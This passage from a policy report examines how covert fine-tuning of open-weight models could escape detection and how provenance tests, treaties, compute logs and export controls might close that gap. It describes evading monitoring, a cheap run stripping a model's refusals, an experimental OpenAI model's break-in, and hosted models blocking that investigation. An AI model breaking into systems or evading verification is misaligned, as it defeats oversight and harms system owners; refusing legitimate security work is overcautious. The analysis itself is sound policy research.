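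Other physical signals are of little use for finding an unknown site. The heavy traffic between servers during training stays inside the building, and an owner can keep the training network off the internet. Sensors that pick up vibration from fans and compressors have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspected site, especially an underground one, but they can't be used to search a country.

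### Chip sales and smuggling

Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales records are a better starting point than a search for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78 per cent of the world's AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings that housed only 15 per cent. Of the 4.5 million chips it had not traced to a specific company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

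Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They use this number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit hardly constrains fine-tuning, because a million chips, if all were as capable as an H100, would be enough for about 4,800 clusters of the size that K2.5 needs.

Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't reveal where it is now or what it is being used for. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that an owner could hide AI chips "in plain sight" among ordinary machines, in a server room inspectors already know about, or move them to another area during an inspection. Both would be much easier with 26 servers than with thousands.

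Governments can use customs data to track chips and other important components across borders. They already have a reason to do so, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. The results so far are mixed. The Justice Department has charged three people with conspiring to divert American AI technology to China. It has arrested two of them and named the third as a fugitive. The department alleges that they used lies and concealment to send "massive quantities" of servers to Chinese customers.

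AI CERTS's *Export Control Violation Crackdown*, a weak source, gives the alleged value of the diverted servers as $2.5 billion. Assuming $40,000 per GPU, including its share of the server, they would hold about 62,500 GPUs, enough for 300 clusters of the size that K2.5 needs. Prosecutors can evidently uncover a scheme this large, but apparently only after a lot of hardware has left. Chips have continued to reach China despite the investigations, according to TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown*.

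Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for 48 K2.5 clusters.

Smuggling matters mainly for buyers who can't get chips legally. An American or European company can order 26 servers, which would cost about $8 million on the same assumption and fit in one lorry. The seller would record the sale, and no authority would have a particular reason to ask about it.

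### Staff, suppliers and intelligence services

People can reveal what a building is for, which satellites and sales records can't. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists employees, contractors and local residents as possible whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous channels for them. It also suggests that intelligence services could interview researchers, search financial records for chip rentals and unusual hiring, and run sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to a secret project.

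These are proposals, and neither work measures how often such methods succeed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* refers to past searches for secret weapons programmes, citing a 2004 official British review that describes mixed results. Intelligence helped expose Libya's nuclear programme and the network that supplied it, but British assessments of Iraq's weapons relied partly on human sources who turned out to be unreliable. Those programmes lasted for years and bought specialised equipment abroad, which gave intelligence services many chances to notice them.

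A fine-tuning project gives outside observers far fewer signs to notice than a huge data centre does. Five engineers could prepare and carry out a trillion-token run in six months, and most of their work would look like ordinary machine learning. Paying a cloud company half a million dollars is unremarkable, and so is hiring someone who has trained large models. Neighbours may notice the noise and new power lines of a huge data centre, but not another 26 servers in a room that already holds hundreds.

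The military projects behind ChatBIT and Defense Llama were easier to discover because their developers wrote about them publicly. Monitoring public research is therefore worthwhile and inexpensive, but these cases provide no evidence about organisations that don't disclose their work.

Whistleblowers also need something to report, and an engineer who helps fine-tune K3 below every legal threshold has usually seen no breach of a reporting law. California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but only at frontier developers, and almost no one who fine-tunes someone else's model counts as one.

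Intelligence services may know more than outsiders realise. But the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that they "develop and operationalize" ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation, which suggests it considers their current abilities inadequate.

### The chance of discovering a covert project

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, its 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated how much AI compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate is between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's total, with 80 per cent confidence, according to a passage from the plan that a reader quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*. It doesn't measure the probability that the United States would discover a hidden project.

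The estimate assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the United States competently enforces the plan's policies. The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains why the hidden share is so small. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and investigators could trace most other chips through the records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. The two governments could therefore find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan estimates that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that owners could declare. That is far more than the 46 per cent Epoch AI covers, but the plan relies on the governments' powers to demand records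 and send inspectors, which Epoch AI lacks.

These figures are fairly reassuring about a secret attempt to build the world's most advanced AI, which would have to compete with projects that have a hundred times as much compute, but they are not reassuring about fine-tuning. At the end of 2025, 0.1 per cent of the world's AI compute was equivalent to about 16,000 H100s, enough for full fine-tuning of K2.5 on 77 clusters at once. An agreement could therefore work as well as its designers hope and still fail to detect any of those clusters.

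Short projects with small teams also have fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose that each participant has a 1 per cent chance per year of giving the project away, independently of the others. The chance of discovery is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of people multiplied by the number of years. For 100 people over three years, it is 95 per cent. For five people over six months, it is 2.5 per cent. The 1 per cent is an invented figure, and leaks are not really independent, but with a rate of 5 per cent the small team would still have only a 12 per cent chance of discovery.

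*Introducing Plan A* warns that such agreements become impossible once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university's hardware, because anyone could then hide a few scattered supercomputers. It treats this as a problem for the coming decades because it assumes the model is trained from scratch. But Princeton University already had a cluster of 300 H100s for its researchers in 2024, more than full fine-tuning of K2.5 requires.

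## What the finished model reveals

Even if nobody notices a fine-tuning run, the finished model may still show which model it came from. Fine-tuning usually preserves most of what a model has learned, along with many accidental features of its weights and answers. A name in network traffic revealed the base of Cursor's Composer 2, but an examiner can also look for these features in the model itself.

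Unrelated models also resemble each other, so an examiner has to work out how closely two of them would match by chance. Statisticians express this as a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least as closely as the two being examined.

### Comparing weights

Developers start training from random weights, so two models of the same design differ in arbitrary ways even if they learn from the same text. For example, each layer contains thousands of small units whose order doesn't affect the output, so the 12th unit in one model may do roughly the same job as the 3,507th in another. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't normally reorder them, so the 12th unit of a fine-tuned copy still most resembles the 12th unit of the original.

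*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether two models are related. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how well the pairing preserves the original order. If the models are unrelated, every order is equally likely, so the p-value is exact whatever data the developers used.

The test covered 21 models with about 7 billion parameters each, or 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. For models derived from Meta's Llama 2, the p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the program to store, while unrelated models gave ordinary values such as 0.25 and 0.64.

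P-values this small make false alarms very rare. If an authority compared K2.5 with a million unrelated models and flagged every p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, it would expect 0.0001 false alarms in total. By comparison, the best power-monitoring classifiers wrongly flag a few per cent of ordinary jobs.

The match also survives long training. One of the 21 models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training. This was 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's original amount, slightly above the European Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers. The largest models in the study had 70 billion parameters. They included Miqu, the Mistral model that leaked in early 2024, which the test linked to Llama 2 70B.

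Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, tested much larger models. They compare embedding tables, which hold a list of n numbers for every token in a model's vocabulary. A program calculates the rotation that best lines up one table with the other. A fine-tuned copy needs almost no rotation, while for an unrelated model the best rotation is random. The score c measures how little rotation is needed, up to a maximum of n, and gives approximately

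p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! corrects for the program trying every possible reordering of the columns and keeping the best one. In one experiment, Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The model scored 326 out of a possible 896, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

The method made no errors on a public benchmark of related and unrelated models. It also identified DeepSeek-V3.1 as related to its predecessor, and found no significant link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. These are only a few results at that scale, but larger models should be easier to test because they have more numbers to compare.

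Neither method detects distillation, because a model trained on another's answers starts from its own random weights. Zhang and Goldstein's method also can't reconstruct a family tree, so it doesn't show which two of three related models are closest. And an examiner needs the weights of both models, which rules out models like Composer 2.5 that a company offers only as a service.

### Comparing answers

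An examiner who can see only a suspect model's outputs can test whether it came from a candidate parent model by giving both the same prompts. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) prompt both with random snippets of text and count how often the two models choose the same next token. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the method also compares the suspect with several unrelated control models. It accepts the candidate as the parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with any control.

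Suppose a suspect model agrees with K2.5 on 620 of 1,000 snippets and with the closest control on 480. Chance would typically move either count by about 16, so a gap of 140 is very unlikely to be luck. The gap could still have a cause other than descent from K2.5, such as similar training data that none of the controls shared.

Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models to see which pairs were related. They found 80 to 90 per cent of all related pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs they flagged were related. The largest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, about 1/260 of K2.5's total. They expect heavy fine-tuning to weaken the test.

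*One Token Is Enough* (2026) covers 165 models available through a commercial service and uses only single-token answers. The method assigned 59.5 per cent of models to the right family, against 18.4 per cent by chance. In a separate test of whether a service was running a particular model, the error rate was 7.3 per cent, both for wrongly accepting a model and for wrongly rejecting one. This error rate is low enough for choosing which services to investigate, but too high to support an accusation.

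Writer, an American AI company, sells a model called Palmyra X5 as its own and has not named a base model for it. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match in one-word answers, but rightly notes that this doesn't prove one was derived from the other. Zhu and colleagues found that some independently trained models give answers closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama does, even though Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2.

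*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the original training data. A model retains text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no correlation with its order, so any significant correlation is evidence of descent.

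The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but an examiner can compensate by testing more examples. At a correlation of 0.01, about 300,000 examples give a p-value of 10⁻⁸. Kuditipudi and colleagues reached that level for all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned models they tested, whose base models had 1 to 12 billion parameters. They also found that a widely used research model had apparently been trained on a different version of its dataset from the one documented.

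In one 7-billion-parameter model, the trace was still detectable after 2.3 trillion further tokens of training, though the test then needed 256 million tokens of queries. The developer had done that training on a reshuffled version of the same data, so the result is weaker evidence that the trace would survive a modifier's training on new data.

The test is hard to use in practice because the examiner needs the original training data in the order it was used, which developers of leading open models rarely publish. Moonshot could run the test on a suspected copy of K2.5, but an authority would need Moonshot's help. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

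### Marks placed before release

A developer can also plant a mark in a model before publishing it, for example by training the model to answer a secret question with a secret reply. If the reply encodes 32 bits and an unrelated model's answers are like coin flips, that model's chance of matching every bit is 1 in 2³², or about one in 4.3 billion. Allowing up to three wrong bits, in case later training has damaged the mark, raises the chance of a false match to about one in 780,000.

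*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) tests a more elaborate mark, spread over the content of many answers, in three families of models. Nearly all of the mark's bits survived fine-tuning on three public collections of instructions and answers. But those collections are small, and one of the models was Llama 3.2 3B, which has about 1/350 of K2.5's parameters. The results suggest that a mark would survive a run like the insurer's, but they don't show that it would survive fine-tuning on a trillion tokens.

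Watermarks, which are statistical patterns in the text a model writes, seem less durable. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning often destroyed them.

An unusual skill can serve as an accidental mark of a model's origin. Zhang and Goldstein recount a 2024 case in which people linked a model called Llama3-V to the Chinese model MiniCPM by asking it to read rare inscriptions on ancient bones. Without such a skill, the method works only if the developer marked the model before releasing it, and nobody can add a mark to the copies of K2.5 that people have already downloaded.

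### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed on the code-sharing site GitHub that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the weights are spread (their standard deviation) in each of four attention matrices per layer. This gives four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, with an average of 0.927. For most other pairs of models, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7.

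Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, copying a conventional model's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and training the result further. They pointed out that Alibaba had openly made an earlier model this way, and that model's attention curves still resembled its parent's. They also found similar curves in other parts of Pangu and Qwen. Critics of Huawei also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice left in Pangu's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

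Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying it had not based Pangu on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and acknowledged using other developers' open-source code. That could explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse code for running a model without reusing any weights.

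It doesn't explain the correlation, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The method reduces the millions of weights in each matrix to one number. Two independent models could have similar curves just because their designs and training methods are similar. Yoon and colleagues compared only a dozen models in their widest analysis, and some pairs within the Qwen family also reached about 0.9. They don't calculate how often unrelated models would score 0.927.

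Later tests of the method have had mixed results. It was 99.6 per cent accurate on the benchmark Zhang and Goldstein used, so a high score is a good reason to look more closely. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that this and similar methods can fail to distinguish models in many situations.

The sources were not ideal either. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI was anonymous and that its analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Whistle-blowers also made allegations against Huawei, according to *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

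The correlation justified an investigation but did not prove copying. Both sets of weights were public, so independent researchers could apply stronger tests. Huawei could also have published training logs or early versions of the model. Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu among models "of unclear origin" in a version of their paper dated February 2026, seven months after the accusation.

### What ancestry leaves open

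Even a conclusive match shows only that two models share a history, which is usually lawful when the weights are open. It also doesn't reveal who modified the model, which may have been uploaded anonymously.

A weight comparison also does not show how much compute the modifier used. Someone could train K2.5 on one trillion tokens or on 15 trillion, and the comparison would very probably give an extremely small p-value for both, even though the first run is far below the Commission's one-third line and the second is well above it. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones can show whether the modifier used LoRA, which gives the differences a simple structure, but not how long the run lasted.

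The date of the run is almost as uncertain. The run began after the modifier obtained the original weights and ended before the new model appeared.

An examiner can learn something about why a model was fine-tuned by testing how it has changed. If a copy of K2.5 refuses far less often than the original, somebody has probably removed its safeguards deliberately, though fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken them. If the copy is much better at finding software flaws, its owner may want to fix them or exploit them.

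All of this requires access to the model. A defence ministry that fine-tunes K3 for its own analysts publishes no weights and answers no outside questions. If text from such a model reaches the public, an examiner might still trace it to K3. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested two ways to do this, both of which use the original developer's training data. One needs several hundred thousand tokens of text. The other can work with a few hundred, but it requires retraining copies of the original model on reshuffled data and loses its power after substantial fine-tuning.

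Evidence from a published model comes too late to prevent its release. To stop a dangerous release, a regulator has to know about the training run beforehand, and the EU's notification rule makes that possible only for the largest runs. Suppose a company trains K2.5 on a trillion tokens for 27 days, tests the result for a month and then publishes the weights. An examiner as quick as HonestAGI would identify the base model about two months after training began, when anyone could already have downloaded the weights.

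Late evidence is more useful for enforcement and repair. Nikolić and colleagues note that when someone finds a security flaw in a base model, organisations need to know which of their other models derive from it. A strong match could also give an authority grounds to ask whoever modified the model for their computing bills, which would show the size of the run far better than the weights can.

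## Proposals for closing the gap

An examiner can often trace a published model to its base, but only after the run is over. Researchers and governments have proposed ways to learn of such runs sooner, or to limit which models they can start from. Each proposal can be judged by how much it would burden the many organisations that, like the insurer, fine-tune models for harmless reasons, and by whether it would reveal runs of the sizes worked out earlier. On K2.5, the billion-token run takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations and the trillion-token run takes 1.9 × 10²³. Cursor used an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations on Composer 2.5.

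### A limit of 10²³ operations and clusters of 16 chips

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but think governments can stop large modifications.

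Runs above 10²² operations would need approval. On K2.5, that threshold is about 52 billion tokens, or $19,000 to $27,000 in rented H100 time. The company would have to report all its code and data to the treaty's technical body, use only training methods from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The trillion-token run and Composer 2 would both be illegal. The billion-token run would not need approval because it is about a fiftieth of the threshold, and the $500 run that removed most of K2.5's refusals is also too small.

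The treaty would also require governments to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and full fine-tuning of K2.5 needs 13 times as many. Even if the model fitted in their memory, 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of rated speed would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about 11 months to complete the trillion-token run. The rule would not cover a single server with eight H100s, which can hold K2.5 for a small LoRA run.

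Very little would change for the insurer. It would rent chips in a declared data centre, which could stay in private hands, and its run would need no approval. Universities would be affected more, since 16 H100s is about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Some owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. But it might be onerous for a hospital that bought its own servers to keep patient records on site.

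The limits would probably have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The limit of 16 H100s would therefore have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training much more efficient, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

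Enforcement would be weakest for clusters of the size fine-tuning needs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. For smaller ones, they rely mainly on domestic authorities, which could use sales records, interviews and a legal duty to report. That should work well against a company, but a government that wanted to hide its own 208-GPU project would control those authorities. The treaty would let other states request inspections at short notice, but they would first need a reason to suspect a particular building.

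Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. MIRI suggests that the United States and China start gradually, first tracking chips at home and later notifying each other of major training runs.

### Checks built into chips

Governments would not need to gather chips in declared facilities if they could verify how the chips were used through checks built into the chips themselves. Scher and colleagues, citing a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, expect such checks to take two to five more years to develop if they must withstand secret cheating by a capable state. Less secure versions might be possible within months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since the 2024 report.

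Location checks are closer to use. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can solve, and times the response. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of one millisecond or less means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software and demonstrated it privately.

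Checking where chips are located could expose smuggled servers, but it would not show what a chip is being used for. A bank in Ohio that fine-tuned K3 in its own server room would pass every location check.

In 2025 Baker and colleagues proposed using six layers of evidence to verify compliance with an international agreement. The layers include security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If each layer missed half of all violations, six fully independent layers would together miss 1.6 per cent.

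Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for AI work on thousands of high-end chips, and they note that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested most of the technology. An undeclared 208-GPU cluster would have no monitoring devices attached, and a team of five engineers would include few potential whistleblowers, so the calculation above would not apply.

### Logging everything a company computes

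In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies account for every GPU-hour they use, so that outsiders can verify that a company has slowed its development of new capabilities and is using its chips for other work, such as serving customers.

Each company would keep a database of all its computing jobs. The entry for a research job would include its owner, GPU type, time, code and datasets. The company would use AI and its own staff to sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check them.

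At a participating company, even the billion-token run would have its own entry, with a pointer to the training data. This is more detail than a cloud provider or a satellite could supply, but the run would not be visible in the published totals. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI's chips supply the equivalent of about 585 million H100-hours every two weeks, and the trillion-token run would use 0.02 per cent of that.

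The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, such research uses 4 per cent of compute. If the share were the same at OpenAI and the company misclassified the trillion-token run as this kind of research, the run would have roughly a one in six chance of appearing in the report.

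Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, for example by training on outside computers or misclassifying their research. Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the uncertain part at OpenAI would equal about 104,000 H100s, enough to complete a trillion-token run on K2.5 every hour and a quarter. That error may be acceptable for checking a slowdown, but it is far too large for finding a fine-tuning run.

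The scheme is meant for AI companies, so the insurer and a defence ministry would have nothing to log. Those companies' customers would lose some privacy, because the database would include transcripts of their exchanges with a model, except where the company has agreed not to retain them.

### Duties on modifiers and on large companies

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three ways to deal with modified models. Lawmakers could regulate modifiers directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and duties on original developers. They would directly regulate only modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and might require them to test the new model for dangerous capabilities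 and report the results.

Duties on the original developer work best when the developer keeps the weights and offers fine-tuning as a service, because it can then refuse a job. Moonshot can't stop someone who has already downloaded K2.5 from fine-tuning it. For open models, an authority would learn of the run only if whoever does the fine-tuning had a direct duty to report it.

Such a duty could be just a one-page notice, required by law from anyone who uses more than 10²³ operations to further train a model whose original training took more than 10²⁴. This would cover the trillion-token run on K2.5 without affecting the insurer, since 10²³ operations cost at least $190,000 in rented H100 time. It would not reach the $500 run, criminals or, in most countries, the military.

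Another approach is to regulate companies instead of models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested deciding which companies to cover by criteria such as their spending on AI research and development. A covered company might have to account for all its AI work, including fine-tuning and models it used only internally. It couldn't avoid the rules by splitting up a training run or starting from someone else's weights.

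Which companies the rule covers depends on the spending threshold. A threshold of $1 billion a year in AI research spending would cover the leading laboratories and exempt ordinary insurers and hospitals. It would also miss a company that spent $65 million to $93 million on a run the size of Composer 2.5's and little else on AI research. A $50 million threshold would include that company, but no plausible threshold would be low enough to cover a run costing half a million dollars. American state laws already use a revenue test, but only for developers above their compute threshold.

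### Control before release

Governments can also act before a developer publishes a model's weights. This would limit which models others could fine-tune, though it wouldn't reveal any fine-tuning runs.

The United States has mostly avoided restricting open weights. A federal report in July 2024 recommended against restrictions "at this time" and called for continued monitoring, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations. Compute used for later fine-tuning counted towards that total, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), but the controls exempted published weights.

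A modified open model could lose this exemption if the modifier added more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the compute behind the most advanced open model, whichever was higher, according to National Law Review. Composer 2.5 would have passed the 2.5 × 10²⁵ threshold, but its total compute is less than half of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule would probably not have covered it. The department began to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

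A government can restrict a hosted model very quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Khawam, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A similar letter could not have recalled K2.5, an open-weight model. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

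China may now control the most important means of closing the gap, because its companies publish most of the leading open models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that a model's weights would need an export licence if the model had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The draft would ban the export of some models outright, including those very good at writing and running malicious code.

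The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that K3 is large enough to need a licence, but that China's draft controls exclude open-source technology already in the public domain. Future open releases could receive automatic licences, though Colville says it is unclear whether this would be more than paperwork. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. The public consultation on the licences and bans ran until 15 November, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

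A milder form of control is to delay publication. The developer would first offer the model only through its own service, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it held back the largest version of GPT-2 for about nine months. Moonshot waited only 11 days before publishing K3. If every developer waited six months, open models would trail closed ones by about ten months instead of four. That would give software companies more time to fix flaws that the new models could find. Anyone could still fine-tune the model once the delay ended.

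### What exists and what is only on paper

The table compares the proposals using the two smaller runs on K2.5. "Yes" means an authority would learn of the run if the organisation complied.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Billion-token run | Trillion-token run | Main cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above 10²² operations, ban on further training above 10²³ | Draft treaty text | No | Yes, and banned | Inspectors, and disclosure of code and data |
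| Declared sites for clusters above 16 H100s | Draft treaty text | The cluster, if large enough | The cluster | Loss of small private clusters |
| Location checks on chips | Optional software demonstrated | No | No | Small, if the check is secure |
| Workload checks on chips | Research | Possibly | Possibly | Risk of exposing company secrets |
| Full compute logs | Proposal | Only to the company and its auditor | Only to the company and its auditor | Customers' privacy |
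| Duties on modifiers | EU one-third rule in force, others proposed | No | Only with a lower limit | Paperwork, depending on the limit |
| Rules based on company size | Revenue tests in state laws, the rest proposed | Only at covered companies | Only at covered companies | Almost none |
| Export controls on weights | Chinese registration in force, licences proposed | No | No | Fewer or later open models |

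### Chips, weights or use

Supporters of these measures disagree about where to intervene. Some would extend compute monitoring to smaller runs, some would control access to weights, and others would do neither and instead regulate how people use models.

The case for monitoring smaller training runs is that it still works after a model's weights are public. Nobody can recall K3's weights, but anyone who wants to make the model much more capable needs hundreds of chips for weeks. Governments can also count chips more easily than copies of a file.

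The main objection is that this requires a great deal of surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse central chip facilities, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people unprecedented power. Narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control between countries would make abuse less likely.

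That reply is convincing only to readers who think superintelligence may come soon. The treaty offers much less to someone worried about an open model whose refusals have been removed, because a $500 run stays below its limits. A simple requirement to report runs above 10²³ operations would be far less burdensome and would reveal the same larger runs at companies that obey the law. But it would not stop those runs, and other countries could not check that everyone had reported.

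People who favour controls on model weights argue that removing refusals is so cheap that the last good opportunity to prevent harm comes before publication. Testing then burdens a few companies instead of thousands of modifiers. Anthropic supports open models where the risks are limited but wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful ones, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for including open-weight models in the voluntary federal review, and attributes their exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association.

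Restricting weights would affect many people. Alibaba's Qwen models are the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. The paper also describes how Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems to investigate a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in July 2026, because hosted models blocked the work.

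A restriction in one country may also achieve little if developers elsewhere keep publishing. Export controls on open models would probably be "porous and ineffective", according to Just Security. In the United States, courts might strike down a licensing rule. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build constitutional protections into any licensing system.

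Most of these objections are stronger against a general ban than against tests for a few models. Just Security itself favors deciding how to release each model according to its risk, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered approach. Under such a system, a developer would test a worst-case version of a trillion-parameter model, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and publish the model unless that version proved too dangerous. Foreign releases would remain a problem, although China's draft suggests that Beijing shares some of the concern. Companies in this dispute also have commercial interests in it, since Anthropic competes with open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

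Other proposals would regulate use instead, on the grounds that harm comes from what people do with a model. The Atlantic Council piece calls for regulators and prosecutors to focus on "conduct, not code". A law against breaking into computers applies whether the intruder fine-tuned K3 or wrote the program by hand, and it places no burden on the insurer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse.

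*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that the technology behind 15 of them was already in commercial production. These ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the methods and agreed with the first rater on five.

In the same review, however, Ansari rated none of the 20 methods adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes the restrictions built into a model, and no provider can close the account of someone who runs K3 on their own servers. Monitoring use can also intrude on privacy more than monitoring training does, because it involves people's individual questions.

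Few people own the hardware to run K3, so many users of a modified copy would have to rent chips. Ansari also notes that controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning. For example, a company that makes synthetic DNA can screen its orders regardless of which model designed the sequence. Controls on rented chips and DNA orders do little against a defence ministry that runs a fine-tuned K3 in its own building to look for flaws in another country's software.
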